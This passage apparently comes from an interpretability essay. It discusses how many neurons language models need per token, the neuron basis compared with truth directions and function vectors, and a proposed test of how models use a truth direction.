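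inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, questions how much this simplifies matters. Across 23 models, the study measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Each neuron may be easy to describe, but an explanation of a single prediction could still involve hundreds of thousands of them. The study did not test Cammarata's 90% estimate directly.

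This dispute doesn't decide whether truth directions or task vectors are representations. Function vectors come from attention heads, which are separate from MLP neurons. Truth applies to statements on every subject, so a truth direction could combine the output of many neurons that each have a clear, narrower job. Neurons and directions are also less distinct than they sound. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that an MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so every neuron has its own direction. In their tests, these vectors steered models about as well as trained methods, but neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

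Readable neurons could make the third premise easier to test. Researchers could look for neurons that respond to movement along a truth direction and check what those neurons add to the output. If the neurons raised the probability of words such as "wrong" or "however" after false statements on many subjects, that would show how the model uses the direction. If they responded only to particular names or phrases, the direction might only summarize many narrower features.
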